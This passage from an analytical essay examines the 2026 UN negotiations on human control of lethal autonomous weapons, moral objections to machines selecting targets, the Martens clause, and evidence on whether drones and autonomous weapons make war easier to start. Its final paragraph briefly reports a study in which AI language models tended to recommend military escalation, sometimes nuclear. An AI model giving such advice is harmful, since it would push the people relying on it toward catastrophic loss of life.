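Norway and Pakistan preferred the old order. Pakistan argued that if "human" described only the judgement, a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. It also thought judgement should come first because people decide what the law requires before they use controls to achieve it. Norway feared the human role would shrink as armies delegated more tasks to machines. It would accept the new order if the rest of the text made clear that people must be able to direct and limit the weapon.

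The two phrases could have the same legal effect. A time limit that an officer sets in advance is a form of human control under either phrase, and a sentence stating that human beings exercise the control would address Pakistan's first concern. A state's preferred word order also did not reliably show how much control it would accept. China, for example, supported the old order and wanted human control at the core of the paragraph, but it objected to listing limits on a weapon's scale, duration and area of operation.

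### Direct and indirect control

Under the chair's proposal, people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". An operator who approves or vetoes a strike controls the weapon directly, while a commander who sets the area, duration and target profile, and then lets the weapon operate within those limits, controls it indirectly.

Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a legal loophole, because it would allow attacks that nobody supervised in real time. It added that criminal liability depends on a person's intent and knowledge, which would be hard to establish if control became purely technical. Most other speakers accepted indirect control, though Nigeria and Bangladesh accepted it only if it was more than nominal.

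The ICRC accepted it too, reasoning that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In the ICRC's view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A shell that nobody can steer may meet this requirement if its effects stay within a small area that the gunner has checked. An operator with a working video link to a munition may still lack the required control if they cannot tell what it is about to hit.

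This part of the debate favoured defenders such as Wood, who hold that limits set before launch can amount to control. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty, did not ask for a person to supervise every weapon throughout its operation. But delegations disagreed more seriously about how much indirect control is enough.

### Whether a determination before launch is enough

Under the chair's proposal, people could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that using the weapon will comply with IHL. Delegations objected to this condition for opposite reasons.

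Israel thought the paragraph demanded too much because it might require a person to make a determination each time an army used the weapon. Israel held that earlier measures, such as the weapon's design, could be enough. It wanted the paragraph to require a lawful outcome and let states decide how to achieve it.

Norway and Pakistan thought the condition required too little. Norway read it as suggesting that a determination before activation would always be enough, although the duty to take constant care in Article 57 may require a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan objected to the word "provided" because a state could satisfy the paragraph by determining in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. The determination would then replace control, although it was supposed to be the reason for exercising it.

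Ireland proposed alternative wording that called constant direct control unnecessary but required people to "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant control after all, which would contradict the idea of an autonomous weapon. An air defence system may face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, and proposed deleting the reference to the weapon's whole operation.

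Norway answered that the requirement was narrower than Singapore feared. If the law requires a judgement at a particular moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment. A ship's crew would not have to reconsider every shot, but a commander whose munitions spend 40 minutes searching for targets might have to reconsider the attack if refugees appear.

As a compromise, the United States proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. It also acknowledged Ireland's concern that a long time might pass between a judgement and the weapon's effects. To address this, it suggested a separate measure under which people would, "to the extent feasible", redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or monitor the weapon and intervene, where IHL made this necessary.

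Pakistan welcomed the American suggestion about giving effect to judgements but said a difference remained. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If the words required people only to act with care and diligence, a diligent commander would satisfy them whatever the weapon could do.

In the invented case, a commander might study every available report, set tight limits, and launch munitions that nobody can recall. When the refugees arrive, the commander has acted with care but cannot protect them. The proposals differ in how they would treat this situation.

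| Proposal | What people must do | When the refugees arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Ensure lawful use, by direct or indirect means | The commander has only the duties that IHL already imposes |
| Chair's proposal during the session | Determine from the anticipated effects that the use will be lawful | On Pakistan's reading, the commander has already satisfied the paragraph |
| United States | Take feasible measures to suspend, cancel or intervene where IHL requires them | The commander must act if there is a feasible way to do so |
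| Ireland, with Norway's amendment | Judge whether the use is lawful and keep the capacity to act on that judgement, including when circumstances change | The commander must be able to act on a new judgement |

The American and Norwegian versions differ less than their wording suggests, because both depend on what IHL requires. Under either, a commander who cannot reach the munitions may have no duty to act at that moment. The capacity requirement would therefore matter mostly when the army chooses the weapon. A rule about feasible measures could also cover that choice, but it would give an army more room to argue about what is feasible.

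### Whether the measures are duties or options

Pakistan did not want states to pick only the measures that suited them from the list. The ICRC said every measure was necessary for autonomous weapons, although the details would vary. It pointed out that the list was already general, since it set no maximum area or search time, and that armed forces already apply such limits to existing weapons.

Israel described the measures as practical tools and wanted to add the words "where appropriate". Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Norway liked the chair's introductory sentence because it called the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording made agreement easier, but it also allowed both Israel and the ICRC to claim the text supported them.

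The United States did treat three of the measures as duties that the IHL rules on attacks always impose: a responsible chain of human command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. In its view, feasibility would affect how thorough these measures must be, but would not excuse leaving one out. The United States also objected that the draft asked only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, because IHL requires them to actually limit those effects when necessary. On this point it wanted stronger wording than the ICRC, which had accepted "can".

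The American position was weaker on stopping the weapon. The United States rejected a requirement that people be able to deactivate it "in a timely manner", since IHL sets no general time limit on a weapon's operation. It preferred feasible measures for disabling a weapon that no longer served its military purpose, a standard it took from the CCW's protocol on landmines. Under that standard, the ten munitions could stay active after the refugees arrived, because they would still serve a military purpose. Only the separate American proposal on cancelling an engagement might protect the refugees.

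Delegations also disagreed about the chair's removal of a limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the removal, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway suggested that a weapon stop after a set number of attacks until someone authorised more. A limit would change little for the ten munitions, because each can strike only once. It would matter much more for a gun or a reusable drone, which can repeat a mistake until somebody intervenes or it runs out of ammunition.

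Belgium also noticed that the draft did not specify which human had to authorise a substantial change to a weapon's mission. Approval from someone who worked for the weapon's manufacturer would have satisfied the wording. Belgium wanted the approval to come from a human operating the system.

### The final text

On Thursday 3 September the chair introduced his revised draft. He had deleted a paragraph from the December text that told states not to make or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL. According to a second United Nations (2026) transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He moved the remaining negotiations over the four paragraphs on control to an informal meeting that evening. Switzerland called the revised text the minimum it could accept and warned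 against further cuts.

A further United Nations transcript shows that the chair also recorded how the group understood its definition of LAWS. A weapon's capability determines whether it meets the definition, whatever its designers intended. If people choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects among them, the weapon falls within the definition. The chair distinguished this from targeting a specific group that the people conducting the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular military formation. The ten munitions fall within the definition because they search for armoured vehicles in general. If the commander had sent them against one identified column of tanks, the army could argue that they fell outside the definition and that the requirements on control did not apply to the attack.

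The GGE adopted its report by consensus that Friday, 4 September, after the chair stopped the clock so that talks could continue into the night. About a week later, he summarised the report to diplomats preparing the CCW's Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", describes how people exercise them and lists relevant measures. It also contains measures on responsibility and measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life cycle. The risk measures are based on people being able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. It is unclear from the summary whether the report requires people to remain able to act on a later judgement, or only to make a determination beforehand.

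Human Rights Watch welcomed the agreement that human control is necessary but considered the report significantly watered down, and blamed Russia, the United States and others. It found that the final version had dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also concluded that the report covered only IHL and no longer international law as a whole, though the chair's phrase seems broader. Norway had understood similar wording from the United States to include human rights law where that law applies in armed conflict.

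Losing some of the technical terms matters more than losing others. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation conceded that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, but thought a weapon need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The agreed wording probably still implies some predictability, since nobody can anticipate a weapon's effects without being able to predict them to some extent. Traceability is harder to infer from the wording, because even if a commander knows roughly what a weapon will do, investigators may be unable to reconstruct why it struck a particular tractor.

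Before the adoption, Turkey consented to the text but said it interpreted the references to control and human judgement as creating no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not requiring constant direct control. It read "must" in the text as expressing only duties that each state already had. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for compliance with IHL, but that states should choose its "specific forms and methods". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

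### What it would require of a state that already accepts IHL

The report is not a treaty, so by itself it creates no new legal duty. If a later treaty adopted its requirement on control, most of that requirement would resemble duties that states bound by Additional Protocol I already have. Israel and Australia argued that control is only a means of complying with IHL, and the ICRC also derived its version of control from existing rules.

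A requirement of human judgement would usefully rule out some interpretations of the present law. A government that accepted it could hardly maintain, as the British doctrine note of 2011 did, that the weapon's own system may assess the legal principles. A person would have to make the legal judgement, even if machines supplied much of the information.

The measures could add more, because they identify things outsiders can ask about, such as search time and area. But without maximum values, a state that let a munition search 10 square kilometres for 40 minutes and one that let it search a whole province for a month could both claim to have limited its use. Russia's position would let each state choose the controls as well as the values. The measures would change little for the United States, because its own directive already requires limits on time and area.

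The effect could be greater for states outside Additional Protocol I, because a treaty that required all its parties to carry out legal reviews of weapons would give those that joined a definite new duty. Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated that it would carry out such reviews only according to its own obligations, and that the text did not show that customary law requires all states to conduct them. This statement prevents others from claiming that Turkey has already accepted such a duty.

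The agreement still has value because states with very different interests now have a common description of the weapons and a list of controls to discuss. Ukraine argued that not fully defining control and judgement could be a deliberate strategy, as long as states adopted it knowingly. But open wording won't settle a dispute over a particular attack if one government thinks careful planning was enough and another thinks the commander had to be able to intervene.

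### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, Human Rights Watch reported. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in support. Campaign groups wanted the Review Conference to give negotiators one year to write a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed opening talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

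The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November without authorising such negotiations. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The newspaper, which cited the Swiss broadcaster RTS, also reported that most countries favoured binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them.

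Anews reported that the new mandate gives the GGE two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. A binding protocol remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

The consensus rule still allows opponents to block a protocol within the CCW. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive. A treaty outside the CCW could set firmer limits on where and for how long the weapons operate, and a clear duty to keep the capacity to intervene. But it would bind only the states that joined it, and those most likely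 to use the weapons might stay out.

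## The objection to letting a machine select the people to be killed

Suppose a munition searches for people carrying rifles instead of for armoured vehicles. It kills an enemy sentry on an empty hillside. He was not surrendering, and no civilian was near. The army had tested the munition thoroughly, and the commander had confined it to that hillside and accepts responsibility for the death. A lawyer who thinks a judgement before launch can be enough would call the strike lawful. Some critics would still call it wrong, because a machine selected the man it killed.

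Christof Heyns (2013) put this objection to the UN Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He argued that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, using autonomous weapons cannot be justified, even if they could comply with the law and would save lives on average. The objection covers enemy fighters as well as civilians.

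### Decision, dignity and understanding

Critics give at least three reasons why the selection itself is wrong.

One objection is that killing requires a human decision about the particular person. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, wanted a treaty to require an "informed and considered human decision" about the lives at stake in every use of force. He treated whether a machine ought to make such choices as a separate question from whether it could tell fighters from civilians well enough. His model is the law court, where a defendant has a right to question how a rule applies to their case and to appeal to another person's understanding. Software may therefore advise a judge but may not replace one, however well it performs. Armies delegate the authority to kill, but only to people who can bear responsibility for using it.

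The argument from dignity concerns how the weapon treats its victim. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which reports on a meeting of independent experts, explains that on this view the process behind a killing matters as well as the death. The munition detects the sentry only as a pattern of heat and movement with the outline of a rifle, and nothing else about him can affect what happens. Heyns mentions critics who compare this to exterminating vermin. Sparrow made a similar charge against armies that leave nobody responsible for a death, but the argument from dignity applies even when somebody is responsible.

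Other critics hold that only someone who understands death may decide to cause it. Heyns wrote that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. He thought a person had to make the decision and feel the loss of each life. He believed that feeling such losses had restrained people before, since leaders who had made the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations. Soldiers can also show mercy that the law does not require, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum cannot do.

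People often put all three arguments in terms of "delegating" a decision to a machine, but that may be the wrong description. The ICRC's 2026 legal paper maintains that a human always makes the decision to attack, even if machines carry out some of the technical tasks. *Robots and Respect* distinguishes a minimal sense of autonomy, in which a weapon does something significant without direct human oversight, from the strongest sense, in which it would be a moral agent with free will. The munition on the hillside is autonomous only in the minimal sense, so it did not decide to kill the sentry in the way a soldier would have.

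This correction only slightly weakens Asaro's argument, because he can object instead that nobody decided about the sentry. It weakens the argument from understanding more, because if the munition decides nothing, the only decision-maker is the commander, who understands death.

### What each form of control would answer

| Form of control | A human decision about this person | Respect for the person's dignity | A decision by someone who understands death |
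|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and target profile | No | No | Only if the decision to launch is enough |
| Supervision with a veto | Only if the supervisor judges each person | Depends on what the supervisor can see | Only if the supervisor judges each person |
| Approval of every strike | Yes, with enough time and information | Doubtful if the approver sees only a score or coordinates | Yes, if the approver really decides |
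| A responsible chain of command | No | No | Only if the decision to launch is enough |

Limits set before launch do not satisfy Asaro's requirement. Confining the munition to a smaller hillside reduces the number of people it might kill, but nobody has chosen any of them. A chain of command identifies who must answer for the sentry's death, but it does not mean that anyone chose him.

A weapon that recognises faces could be an unusual exception, because people could choose its victim by name. The ICRC (2021) listed hand-held armed quadcopters with facial recognition among the weapons that could become autonomous. If an army programmed one with the face of a single enemy general, the choice of victim would largely meet the demand for a human decision about this person, although nobody would check whether he was surrendering when the quadcopter found him. The argument from dignity would be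 just as strong, because the weapon would identify him by measurements of his face.

Requiring a human to approve every strike comes closest to what Asaro wants, but he considers this necessary rather than sufficient. The approver also needs training, good information, time to deliberate and responsibility for the result. A person who must quickly confirm a stream of targets may be "no better than an automaton", he wrote. The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described for Lavender would not meet these requirements. If a supervisor can only veto attacks, an attack proceeds while the supervisor is undecided, so some people may die without anyone having decided whether to kill them.

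Even careful approval may not answer the argument from dignity, because software that marks a person as a suspected militant reduces that person to data before any officer sees the file. The argument therefore applies to some decision aids as well as to autonomous weapons. An officer may restore some of what the software left out by studying the file and considering the individual, but cannot do so with only a location and a score.

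Whether limits satisfy the argument from understanding depends on how much Heyns's condition requires. He asks for a decision by "a human being somewhere", and a commander who launches ten munitions knowing they may kill ten crews has made such a decision. But he also wants that person to bear the moral burden of each death, which is hard for someone who never learns whom the weapon killed. Elsewhere in his report, Heyns mentions a possible rule that weapons record their strikes and that someone review the footage of every killing, even of lawful targets. This review would confront people with each death, but only after it had happened.

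### Artillery and mines

Defenders reply that armies have always killed people whom nobody selected. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it. An anti-vehicle mine, which most states still regard as lawful, kills the crew of whichever vehicle drives over it. If every killing requires a decision about the particular victim, much of ordinary warfare is wrong.

Critics can answer that the shell does not select anyone. The gunner chose the trench because of the people in it at that moment, whereas the munition on the hillside searched among whoever was there and selected one. Mines are a closer parallel, and Asaro accepts that they are precursors of autonomous weapons. Heyns counts the machine's lack of morality among the reasons states banned landmines. But the ban does not strongly support his argument, because the case for it rested heavily on the civilians mines had killed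 and maimed.

The reply succeeds against the strictest form of Asaro's requirement. A critic who accepts artillery cannot insist on a human decision about each individual, and can only demand one about each attack, made by someone who knows roughly who is there and why they should be attacked. That weaker demand permits the shelling of the trench, but it still counts against a weapon that searches for people over a wide area for hours, because the person who launched it knew little about anyone it might find. The moral requirement then looks much like the ICRC's legal one, that people control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

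### The weapon that makes fewer mistakes

Defenders can also use Heller's comparison with soldiers' mistakes against this objection. If soldiers would make 20 mistaken strikes in a campaign and autonomous weapons would make five, someone who insists on human selection accepts 15 more mistaken strikes so that a person chooses the targets. The civilians at risk might well prefer autonomous weapons.

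Asaro responds that soldiers should have the better software as an adviser. This would preserve much of the benefit when they have time to consult it, but people sometimes overrule good advice, and an enemy may jam the link. Asaro would still leave the decision to a human, because he wants human review even of processes that measurably outperform people.

The ICRC objects to comparing people with machines. It would instead compare people who choose their specific targets with people who use weapons without choosing the specific targets, and it expects the second group to find it harder to limit the harm. This is the right comparison, because people are involved either way. But whether the second group does worse is a question of evidence, and choosing a specific target does not guarantee a better outcome, as when American forces chose to attack a building in Kunduz that was a hospital.

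Mistakes are also only part of what matters to the people under attack. Killing the sentry was not a mistake, so a lower error rate would not have helped him. He might have lived if a soldier had seen him and decided there was no need to shoot. A machine that never broke the law could in principle kill more people than soldiers who sometimes did, because it would never spare anyone it was allowed to kill. Nobody knows how often soldiers show such mercy, or how often fear and anger make them kill people they should have spared.

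### Whether the argument from dignity proves too much

Many lawful ways of killing in war are hard to reconcile with dignity. Shell fragments tear people apart, and a bomb can bury soldiers alive in a bunker. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that it matters to the victims whether a person or a machine decided to attack them. An objection to autonomous weapons based on dignity may therefore apply to most other weapons too.

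Critics answer that they object to the process of selection, not to the injuries. That excludes some of the counterexamples, but a pilot who bombs a barracks may know nothing about the soldiers asleep inside except their coordinates. Comparing war with a court does not help much here, because an army may lawfully kill sleeping enemy soldiers without a hearing, so they do not have a defendant's right to individual consideration. The comparison fits policing better, because police normally have to justify lethal force by what the particular person is doing. Asaro would also apply his principle to policing, including border control and the guarding of prisoners.

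*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that campaigners rely on human dignity more than on the principle of distinction, because better technology is less likely to undermine the dignity argument. This is sensible advice for a campaign, but an argument that test results cannot weaken also gets no support from them, so it has to persuade people by other means. Anderson and Waxman complained that the moral objection stops at a principle "that one either accepts or does not". Asaro replies that the principle is already implicit in the laws of war and in due process. His evidence better supports the general claim that people must make legal judgements than the claim that they must judge each enemy soldier individually.

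### Why many critics would ban only weapons that target people

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people, and to restrict the others. It gave ethical and legal reasons. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked the GGE to add this prohibition to its draft.

The legal reasons are easier to defend than a general appeal to dignity. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He may be a lawful target during the theft if he wants to help the enemy, but he remains protected if he steals for personal gain. Sensors would record the same actions in both cases. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France interpret it as surrender while Canada and the United States interpret it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC adds that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender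 or injury might violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

A ban on targeting people would also not affect most existing systems. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except mines. Remote-controlled sentry guns at some borders and bases could already select people, but a person still had to authorise each shot. Missile defences could keep operating, which makes the ban easier for armed forces to accept than Asaro's broader principle. He also expected states to debate exemptions for missile defences and other borderline cases.

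But people are often inside the objects that these weapons attack. The ten munitions in the invented case search for armoured vehicles, so the ban would not apply to them, yet each successful strike would probably kill a crew that nobody had chosen either. In a note to its 2021 position, the ICRC quotes an earlier joint report's acknowledgement that the ethical concerns could extend to crewed aircraft, vehicles and buildings.

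The argument from dignity gives some support to a rule that forbids autonomous weapons only from targeting people. The munition's target profile describes a tank, so no machine has classified the crew as people to be killed. A more practical reason for the rule is that it makes surrender easier. Soldiers who want to give up can often climb out of a tank and move away, and a weapon that targets only tanks should then ignore them. If the profile describes the human body, they have no such way to stop matching it. But anyone who believes that every killing needs a human decision, or a decision-maker who feels the gravity of each death, has no obvious reason to treat the tank crew differently from the sentry.

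### The Martens clause

Critics who want to turn these moral arguments into legal ones often cite the Martens clause, named after a Russian diplomat at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. States later included it in Additional Protocol I. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause protects civilians and combatants through established custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Critics argue that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, that letting machines select people to kill offends humanity and the public conscience, and that such weapons are therefore already unlawful.

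Defenders of autonomous weapons can dispute each step of this argument. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, so it is debatable whether treaties fail to cover autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, some regard the Martens clause as a binding test of whether a weapon is lawful, and others as an ethical guideline. Heyns took the stronger view, that it prohibits weapons that run counter to the public conscience. On a more cautious reading, the clause bans nothing by itself, but it prevents states from assuming that something is allowed because no treaty forbids it.

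In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice treated the clause as relevant to new military technology, but it did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. Since the court did not infer a complete ban on nuclear weapons from humanity and public conscience, it seems unlikely to infer one on autonomous weapons.

It is also difficult to establish what the public conscience demands. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) analysed a survey that asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether they were lethal and how much they left to the machine. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But people did not reject military AI in general, and those who saw AI as beneficial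 supported it more. Jungherr and colleagues also cite earlier research in which some people's opposition to lethal autonomous weapons depended on how well they expected the weapons to work.

The survey is good evidence that the public is uneasy about these weapons in particular. It does not show that people regard them as intolerable whatever the results of using them, and the six uses it covered did not distinguish attacks on people from attacks on tanks. Opinion could also change during a war, especially in a country that was losing soldiers.

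The Martens clause has influenced treaties more than court decisions. According to the ICRC, ideas of humanity and public conscience helped bring about bans on particular weapons, including the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had used such lasers widely. A state that thinks the clause binds nobody could still support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, for the same moral reasons. It would have to raise those reasons in the negotiations itself, because the GGE removed ethical considerations from its 2026 text.

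## The objection that controlled autonomous weapons still make war easier to start

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow autonomous attacks on tanks, ships and bases. Some critics object to these attacks too, because a government that risks few of its own soldiers may go to war more readily. This objection applies even if the weapons obey the law, hit the right targets and remain under human control.

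Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue as follows:

1. Armed forces replace soldiers with machines in many combat roles.
2. Fewer of the attacker's own people die.
3. The public at home objects less, so the war costs its leaders less politically.
4. Leaders start or escalate wars that they would otherwise have avoided.

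They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons kill no more civilians than conventional forces would, although they consider this optimistic. Better technology would not remove the danger that war becomes easier to start, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers.

The effects would depend on the opponent's strength. A strong state could invade a much weaker one with less opposition at home. The weaker side, unable to kill many of the attacker's soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Between equal powers, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more small clashes, any of which could grow into a larger war. They also expect the public to know less about these wars, since fewer people would be there to report on them.

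### What the paper recommends

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write in their paper's closing impact statement that the risk of conflict arises whether the weapons are "under strict human control or are highly autonomous". In their view, the risk depends only on whether the weapons are critical to warfare and replace people on the battlefield.

They still support human control for other reasons. Ideally, they would like an international ban on weapons that make a lethal decision without direct human involvement at the moment of firing. They also complain that "human-in-the-loop" is becoming meaningless, because the person may do little more than press a "go" button.

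Their main proposal for reducing the risk of war is that states should not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield. Soldiers could work in teams with the machines or fight separately in the same area. Manufacturers should not design weapons for places with no friendly humans, and armies should not field combat units made up entirely of machines.

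Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore endorse human-machine teams, but an operator who approves targets from another continent would not meet their proposal, though he or she would meet many others. They also recommend strong human-in-the-loop requirements as a technical obstacle to all-machine units. This obstacle would be weak wherever good communications let the person in the loop stay at home.

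### Why control standards do not reach the problem

The reasoning fits a simple model in which a leader goes to war if

*G* > *M* + *P*

*G* is the expected gain, *M* is the material cost and *P* is the political damage to the leader from deaths on their own side. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the gain is 100, the material cost 60 and the political cost 70. The total cost is 130, so the leader does not fight. If machines replace enough soldiers to cut the political cost by 60%, it falls to 28 and the total falls to 88, so the leader now has a reason to fight.

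A supervisor who approves every strike from a base far from the front may prevent unlawful strikes, but changes none of these terms, because the supervisor is in no danger of dying in battle. Limits on the search area and a responsible chain of command also leave the calculation unchanged, because they put no one at risk. Sending soldiers with the machines does change it. If enough of them are at risk to bring the political cost back above 40, the leader again stays at peace.

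In the model, the objection matters only when the gain is between 88 and 130, where the machines change the leader's decision. With a gain of 150, the leader would have fought anyway, and with a gain of 80, war would not be worthwhile even with the machines. How many real decisions fall between 88 and 130 is an empirical question.

The defender may have autonomous weapons too. If they raised the attacker's material cost from 60 to 75, the total would be 103 and the leader would stay at peace. According to Jungherr and colleagues, autonomous drones and ground robots have become a source of tactical advantage in Ukraine's defence against Russia. The objection is therefore strongest when only the attacker has such weapons.

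### Whether drones make the public readier to fight

There is little direct evidence about autonomous weapons, so researchers mostly rely on studies of remotely piloted drones. Drones protect their pilots but leave a person in control of every strike, so they are a reasonable test of the argument that war is politically easier to start when fewer of a country's own soldiers are at risk.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, describe two incidents in Bosnia in 1995. An American pilot, Scott O'Grady, was shot down, and his six days in hiding and his rescue became a major media event. An uncrewed Predator shot down that August attracted far less attention.

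The later American campaign in Pakistan also fits the argument. The United States launched four drone strikes there in 2007 and 119 in 2010, in a conflict to which it was not a declared party. But the number fell to 48 in 2012, although the risk to drone pilots had not risen. Walsh and Schulzke associate the fall with tighter rules, which the United States adopted as civilian deaths drew criticism in Pakistan. No one can tell how many of the strikes the United States would have carried out with crewed aircraft if it had not had drones.

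#### The survey experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of the weapon from everything else about a war. Walsh and Schulzke gave Americans a mock news story about al Qaeda training camps in Yemen. Each reader was randomly assigned a version in which the United States planned to attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Readers rated on a seven-point scale whether the attack should go ahead. One sample of 1,000 people was representative of the American population, and a second sample of 1,202 came from an online labour market.

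Large shares of readers supported the attack in every version, though support was somewhat lower for ground troops than for drones. In the representative group, the odds of giving the attack the fullest support were 28% lower among people who read about paratroopers than among those who read about drones. If 50 of every 100 people who read about drones had given the fullest support, about 42 of every 100 who read about paratroopers would have. In the online group, the odds were 35% to 37% lower.

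Drones and crewed aircraft received similar support. Readers expected far more military casualties from a ground attack, but the type of weapon had little effect on how likely they thought the attack was to succeed or to kill civilians. This suggests that concern for American soldiers caused the difference in support between ground and air attacks. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that critics had overstated the danger that drones would make the public more willing to fight.

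The remaining effect may come partly from what readers infer about the conflict rather than from the weapon itself. For example, they may assume that leaders chose drones because a ground attack would be especially dangerous. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three further experiments in which they led readers to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for drones and ground troops no longer differed.

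These results weaken the third step of the argument, at least for American attacks on terrorists. They are less informative about long wars. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq had considerable public support at first and lost it later, and a survey about a planned attack cannot measure how opinion changes as soldiers die. If machines did most of the fighting, support might fall less, and leaders who expected this might be more willing to start a war.

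Leaders may also respond differently from the public. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research in which American presidents and national security officials were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. Leaders' preferences matter more directly than those of survey respondents, because leaders often decide on small operations before most voters hear of them.

#### Dislike of autonomy as a political cost

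Civilian deaths may also turn the public against a war. Lawfare describes an earlier experiment by Walsh in which expected civilian deaths may have reduced support more than American military deaths did. A government that used autonomous weapons carelessly could therefore lose much of the political benefit of protecting its soldiers.

Jungherr and colleagues found public unease about fully autonomous lethal force. Their survey asked how appropriate each use of AI was, so it does not measure willingness to go to war. But if voters dislike autonomous killing, a leader who relies on it may also lose political support, which the simple model omits.

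If leaders promise human control, voters might accept a war fought with autonomous weapons that they would otherwise have opposed. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that stronger control would always make leaders more cautious, even if it made the weapons safer to use.

### What happens when a machine is shot down

Machines may also affect how a conflict develops after it has begun. Lin-Greenberg tested this with wargames in which 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams, played American military planners. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Three teams learned that all four people aboard had died. The other four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone.

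All three teams that had lost a crew proposed retaliatory military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred measures such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, moving later flights away from the border or sending fighters to escort them. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes regardless of what they lost, the chance of all three being assigned to the crewed version is 1 in 35. This is suggestive for such a small study, and Lin-Greenberg reports that a separate survey of military officers supported the result.

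Some real cases follow the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed a $130 million US navy drone, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said that having somebody on board would have made "a big, big difference".

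Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense confrontations, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk about his book of that name. Whether serious crises become more common depends on the size of the two effects. If drones tripled the number of incidents but cut the share that escalated by three-quarters, serious crises would become rarer.

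Players sometimes saw a military advantage in putting people at risk. Given a choice between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft, some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019). Many teams wanted to send both. A government that needs to convince a rival of its determination may therefore still send people. The article also raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react as the American teams did.

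The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found applies to the side that loses a machine. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank kills its crew, and the other side may respond to those deaths as it would to any others. People in the wargames also had half an hour to think. That restraint might disappear if a state let software decide how to respond to an attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI language models tended to recommend escalation, sometimes with nuclear weapons. Those models are well out of date, so the result does not show how current ones would behave.

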